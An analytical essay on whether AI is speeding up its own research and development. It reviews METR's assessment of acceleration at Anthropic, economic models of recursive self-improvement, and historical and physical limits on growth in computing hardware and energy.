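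One test outside the companies uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The contestants, nearly all human, made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, but AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

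Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly and then has little to do until somebody builds a taller one. So if machines make a burst of improvements right after a new model is released, that pace may not last.

### Two years of progress in one

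METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

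METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. If it is correct, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The models helped mostly as assistants to researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

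In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The figures of 12 and 1.9 may be compatible. If writing code makes up just over half of the work at an AI company, and it becomes eight times as fast while the rest doesn't change, the company as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the company would go only 2.2 times as fast, so a further large gain would have to come from speeding up the rest of the work.

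Anthropic's estimates had been lower. The September technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, so neither amounted to a sustained doubling. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

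Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that a list of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

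METR also listed reasons its figure might be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, which could exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the figure could be too low for future years if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and was not confident in this conclusion.

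### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace with AI and still not be in a loop that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, asks whether growth would go on speeding up if human labour, training computing and other outside inputs stayed fixed. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three links, and growth accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

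1. The return to research is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from Epoch AI's index. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, if it helps as much as a doubling of training computing.
3. The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. For the product to reach 1, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

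The figure of 15% per point is the familiar threshold in different units. When r = 1, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort, and 4.5 points at 15% each nearly double it.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when the older model came out, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Research effort would therefore rise by a little under 50% for each doubling of efficiency, about half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

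Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is almost certainly an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of what research needs. If labour has a weight of one third, the 9% becomes about 3%. But the threshold could also be lower. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research input still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% a point. If the 9% is correct, it would exceed that threshold. In a note on the METR website, two of the nine call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Such notes get less review than METR's reports (METR, 2026).

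The newest polls at Anthropic would change the result if they were reliable. Employees estimated their productivity at twice the level they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort doubled while the index rose by fewer than about five points, the response would be above 15%. But the doubling is self-reported, and giving it one third of the weight would again bring the response well below the threshold.

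The model also allows for "growth spurts". AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and not others. For instance, a routine that already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Progress on the easy parts then speeds up until the difficult parts account for nearly all of the cost.

A loop that fails this test with a fixed supply of chips could still pass if revenue from better AI pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues write down a condition that includes this economic loop, but they calibrate only the simpler model, both for simplicity and because they expect the economic loop to be slower.

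### A step up or a rising curve

METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress, is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every six months or slightly longer since 2019, about every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These estimates fit a shrinking doubling time. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR has meanwhile changed its tasks and method, so the latest figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the doubling time has not clearly continued to fall.

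Epoch AI's index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the rate then held steady at 14 or 15 points a year. Each doubling of effective computing adds roughly the same number of points, so a steady rise in points means that effective computing is growing exponentially. The index therefore shows one period of exponential growth followed by a faster one.

AI speeding up AI research can hardly explain why progress doubled its pace in 2024. Coding agents barely existed then, and AI tools were still slowing down experienced programmers a year later. More likely causes are larger budgets and a new training method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another doubling would therefore not by itself prove that AI was speeding up its own improvement.

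A total's growth rate can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Even if each company's growth rate stays constant, the combined rate rises towards tenfold a year, but not above it.

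The evidence that Anthropic's rate of progress is still rising depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress otherwise. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Three good ones finished training between July and October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a jump that ended in the spring, but they could also belong to a new, faster exponential. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra says Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but a company could do that either on a faster exponential or with a rate of progress that keeps rising.

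The kinds of tasks AI has become better at may matter as much as how quickly it has improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and added open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to writing code. This difference between tasks would help explain how Anthropic's benchmark scores could accelerate while OpenAI's models made slow progress on real research, though the two companies' figures measure different things.

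A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on whether the acceleration was a single step or part of a continuing curve. If effective computing used to grow tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, Anthropic's two years of progress were a hundredfold gain. If that gain raised the growth rate 1.9-fold, and each further hundredfold gain would do the same, the feedback exponent ε is ln 1.9 divided by ln 100, or 0.14, and the blow-up formula gives a date about 20 months away. If the change was a single step, ε is zero from now on and there is no blow-up. The first estimate leans towards strong feedback, because it assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that spending on chips keeps rising as before.

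Six more months of data would barely distinguish the step from the curve. The step would bring 0.95 years' worth of progress at the old pace and the curve would bring 1.13, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After a full year, the figures would be 1.9 and 2.9.

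## How far the hardware trend has run and where physics stops it

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected the speeds and prices of 253 calculating machines and computers. He compared them with a clerk who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Over the whole period, performance improved on the clerk's by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

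Almost none of this gain came before the Second World War. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to about 1944. Before then, his estimate of the yearly gain in computing per dollar is 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. His later growth rates imply these doubling times:

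| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil put the doubling time for computing at three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and one year by 2005. Nordhaus's data roughly support the last two figures but not the first. Doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper, but in an earlier version of his study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus put the improvement over the whole century before World War II at perhaps tenfold. The later fall in cost was uneven, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow years in the middle of it.

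After 2005 the doubling time got longer again. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives a tenfold gain every four years over the previous 25 years, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. But at the rate of the last six to eight years of that period, a tenfold gain would have taken 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of three to five years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found no particular sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. For AI chips since 2023, the doubling time is 1.7 years. These series cover different kinds of chip, so small differences between them mean little, but none comes close to the doubling time of under a year that Kurzweil's formula implies for the 2020s.

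The long record looks more like one of Hanson's jumps from a slow exponential to a fast one than like a hyperbola. Between about 1950 and 2000, computing per dollar rose roughly eight-billion-fold, but its growth rate rose by only about a third. That corresponds to a feedback exponent ε of about 0.013, which is almost exactly exponential growth. People did the research throughout, so the record doesn't predict what would happen if machines did the designing. But because the trend so far isn't hyperbolic, anyone who expects hyperbolic growth has to expect it from a change in who does the research.

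### What ended, and when

Until the early 2000s, each generation of smaller transistors switched faster and could run at a lower voltage, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, required the voltage to keep falling, but at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off.

Moore told a chip conference in 2003 that "No exponential is forever". Within a year, the gains in power efficiency from shrinking transistors had stalled, according to the IET's *Is AI the over-hyped bubble that is about to burst?*, and clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz ever since. The number of operations a chip can do per joule of energy kept rising, but more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that it doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and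 has doubled about every 2.7 years since.

For more than twenty years, chips have improved mainly by doing more things at the same time. This helps to run more designers, but it makes a single designer faster only if the work of one mind can spread over more circuits. That is a problem for Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in which each doubling of hardware makes every designer think twice as fast.

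Transistor counts kept rising. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first processor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion. The count doubled about every two years in both intervals, although the H100 is also nearly four times as large as the Pentium 4. The H100 is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece, so manufacturers now join two such pieces together. Nvidia's transistor count per piece rose from 80 billion in 2022 to about 168 billion in the Rubin chips of 2026, a doubling in nearly four years.

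The fall in the cost of a transistor has no such clear end date. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* defines Moore's law as twice as many transistors for the same price every two years, and finds that it has already stalled or will soon hit physical limits, depending on the metric. In slides from January 2026, the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy dates the end of both Moore's law and Dennard scaling, and the resulting standstill in ordinary processors, to around 2012. He adds that the time between manufacturing generations is increasing and that on-chip memory is shrinking more slowly than logic. Memory takes up 44% of the silicon in one of Google's early AI chips, so if everything else shrank by half and the memory stayed the same size, the whole chip would shrink by only 28%.

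### Current rates for AI chips

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per piece of silicon, Nvidia, 2022–2026 | 20% | 3.7 years |
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Operations per joule | 29% to 34% | 2.4 to 2.7 years |

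Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the longer price series and the slower energy figure, a doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years. It also gives an efficiency gain of roughly 40% a year, which is inconsistent with that figure because it would mean a doubling every two years. Its example is closer to the slower figure. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a doubling time of 2.5 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an efficiency gain of 34% a year for complete machines.

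The gain of 49% a year has a 90% range of 36% to 66%, so it may not be a real departure from the longer trend. An older comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, gives a doubling time of 2.95 years for the top graphics processors, or 2.3 years when it counts 16-bit operations.

### How little came from smaller transistors

NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a thousandfold rise in single-chip speed over ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100.

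| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 |

Manufacturing accounts for only about an eighth of the doublings. That share probably understates its contribution, because the H100 has about eleven times as many transistors as the K20X, and the circuits for the larger instructions required additional transistors.

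The two largest gains are hard to repeat. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. According to slides from the 2021 MLSys conference, this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic when a chip does one 16-bit multiplication and addition at a time. When a single instruction multiplies blocks of 8-bit numbers, the overhead falls to 16% of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.16.

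The gains from using shorter numbers are also nearly exhausted. Chips already offer 4-bit formats, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A later version of the Nvidia breakdown, published by the National Academies, adds the B200, which is five times as fast as the H100. A factor of four comes from halving the length of the numbers and doubling the area of silicon. Hennessy writes that the "easy gains" from specialised chips are "largely harvested".

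Price-performance has recently improved by 49% a year, even after correcting for the use of shorter numbers. Epoch AI makes this correction by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no better. Part of the improvement comes from larger chips and part from lower prices, and neither can continue forever.

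### Brain-level computing for $1,000

Kurzweil predicted that by 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate of one brain's computing power. But even at the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought only about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument and reports that he expected the same money to buy 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s.

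The table extends both price trends from there.

| Operations per second of one brain | At 49% a year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | already passed | already passed |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's high estimate) | 2041 | 2048 |

So the old extrapolation comes true by 2035 if Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is right, and narrowly misses if Kurzweil's is. Even at the slow rates that AI Impacts found before 2015, hardware would reach Carlsmith's figure between 2033 and 2038. Kurzweil's predicted date for reaching 10¹⁶ was off by at least 13 years.

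These dates are too early because they again use peak speeds and count only the price of the chips. But the average price includes Nvidia's profit, which pushes the dates later. Google gets its own chips nearly at cost, and $1,000 spent on its TPU v6e already buys 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Kurzweil forecast spending more accurately than prices. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and spending on AI chips and data centres alone was close to that in 2026. At his price of $1,000 for 10¹⁷ calculations per second, a trillion dollars would buy as much computing power each year as he estimated all human brains provide. But if the 49% trend continues, $1,000 will buy only about a fiftieth as much as he assumed at the end of 2031. AI Impacts points out that he gives no clear reason for placing the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected each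 year's production to be a billion times humanity's computing power, rather than when production first matches it.

### Transistors, wires and heat

The names of chip generations, such as "3 nanometre", no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. In the 3 nanometre generation, neighbouring gates (the parts of transistors that switch the current) are about 48 nm apart. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, this distance falls only to 38 nm by 2037. If nothing else changed, transistor density would rise 1.6-fold in fifteen years.

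Physics would allow transistors to shrink further. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every half a nanometre, and published estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 to 3 nm. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that shrinking will stop at or before 0.7 nm. A transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the spacing between transistors could in principle fall to between 2.5 and 15 nm, which would raise density by a factor of 10 to 370.

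Heat is a tighter limit. An H100 turns 700 watts into heat on an area about the size of a large postage stamp. With ten times as many transistors, each using as much energy as now, it would have to get rid of 7,000 watts. Further gains in density are therefore useful only if each operation takes less energy, and this is the quantity for which Ho and colleagues calculated a limit. They add up two costs:

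energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy of one switch and N is the number of switches in an operation. The second term is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors, with one wire per switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage.

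Wires probably now use more energy than transistors, because shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it uses, while a metre of wire still takes the same charge. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per metre of wire stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Spacing the wires further apart would lower it, but signals would then have to travel further, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

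| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 200 picofarads | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| L, wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Voltage matters most because the energy depends on its square. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy in the wires 49-fold. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

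Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges, and from ranges of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. The results center on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assume that an operation's energy rises with the square of the number's length, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Their summary gives a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

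At one doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release, chips would use up a 207-fold gain around 2043. They would use up a 50-fold gain around 2037 and a 1,000-fold gain around 2049. The remaining room depends somewhat on the conversion between number lengths. On real chips, halving the length of the numbers only about doubles the speed. If an H100 could do 4-bit arithmetic at four times its 16-bit speed, the remaining room for 4-bit work would be about 840-fold.

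The limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years. If chips became free and nothing else changed, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. With the 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, it would get about 2,300 times cheaper, which is 11 more doublings of computing per dollar, unless electricity also gets cheaper.

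### Below the conventional limit

The 207-fold figure applies only to conventional chips, which Ho and colleagues define to exclude analogue chips, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. Engineers have changed technology before, and Nordhaus's record runs from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain running on about 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 18 times as many as an H100 does with 8-bit numbers but still within the limit for conventional chips.

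A more fundamental limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Most logic gates discard information. If a gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, then an output of 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. Landauer's principle sets the least heat that discarding one bit can produce, which is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, turns this into a limit on computing:

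1. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one. It therefore erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps.
3. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Chips do about 10¹³ today, which leaves a factor of about three million.

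A factor of three million is between 21 and 22 doublings, or nearly 60 years at the present rate. Ordinary chips have less room to improve. Ho and colleagues point out that a bit held by so little energy would be unreliable, and that storing it reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. If a chip loses that energy every time it switches, the factor falls to between 30,000 and 300,000.

Reversible computing might get below Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that discard information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so the chip can, in principle, recover and reuse most of the energy in its circuits. To do so, it has to move charge slowly, so each circuit does less work per second and the same output takes more circuits. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical blog post, adds that error correction is harder,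 the designs are more complicated and perfect reversibility is impossible. Its author sees more use for the idea in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of. Nobody has built a reversible processor that competes with a conventional one, so it seems best to treat this as a possibility rather than count it as part of the room left for growth.

### The energy available on Earth

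Total computing power can keep growing after individual chips stop improving, as long as there is electricity to run more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the power needs of the leading AI machines have doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest used about 300 megawatts. If that doubling continued, a single machine would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today by about 2038.

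Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. The estimated share already looks low, because Epoch AI puts the capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts. Thirty gigawatts in constant use would be close to 1% of world electricity, and rising from there to 30% would be about a 33-fold increase.

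Capturing more sunlight could raise the limit much further. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. This would require capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so it is more a theoretical limit than a practical goal. Capturing the sun's whole output from space would increase the supply by another factor of a billion.

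Computing power would grow by a factor of about 7,000 to 20,000 if chips reached the conventional limit on their energy efficiency and computing expanded as far as today's electricity supply allows. It would grow nearly a trillion-fold if it reached Forethought's more distant limits, which are Landauer's limit for chip efficiency and the solar power available on Earth for energy.

### The same ceiling at two speeds

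Even the lowest of these totals leaves room for a thousandfold gain, but how long that gain would take depends on the type of growth. Starting from a two-year doubling time, it takes about 20 years with exponential growth and about 3.6 years with hyperbolic growth at ε = 0.8, the value from the history of chip research without duplicated effort.

No real curve would keep its shape right up to the ceiling. A simple way to include this is to multiply the growth rate by the share of doublings that remain:

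growth rate = g₀ x^ε (1 − log x / log K)

Here x is computing power relative to the start and K is the ceiling. In the next table, K is 10,000, which allows a little over 13 doublings.

| Gain | Exponential, no ceiling | Exponential, with ceiling | Hyperbolic, no ceiling | Hyperbolic, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 years | 7.6 years | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 100-fold | 13.3 years | 18.4 years | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
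| 1,000-fold | 19.9 years | 36.8 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 5,000-fold | 24.6 years | 68.7 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years |

With the ceiling, total computing power follows an S-shaped curve in both cases. The exponential's doubling time lengthens from the start, reaching four years when computing has grown a hundredfold and eight years at a thousandfold. The hyperbola keeps accelerating until computing has grown about 2,900-fold, then flattens abruptly. The ceiling therefore widens the gap between when the two reach a thousandfold gain, from about 16 years to more than 32.

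The hyperbolic curve in this example doubles every nine days at its fastest, so factory delays would slow it long before physical limits did. The value of ε is also doubtful near those limits, because it comes from decades when chips were still far from them.

The ceiling matters more the later machines take over the research, because human engineers will already have made some of the possible improvements. If the limit for conventional chips is 207 times the efficiency of the H100 and human engineers keep doubling efficiency every 2.7 years, machines that took over in 2030 could still improve it by a factor of about 27, but by 2040 only a factor of two would remain. Once they reached the limit, machines could get more computing only by building more chips or by finding a different kind of chip.
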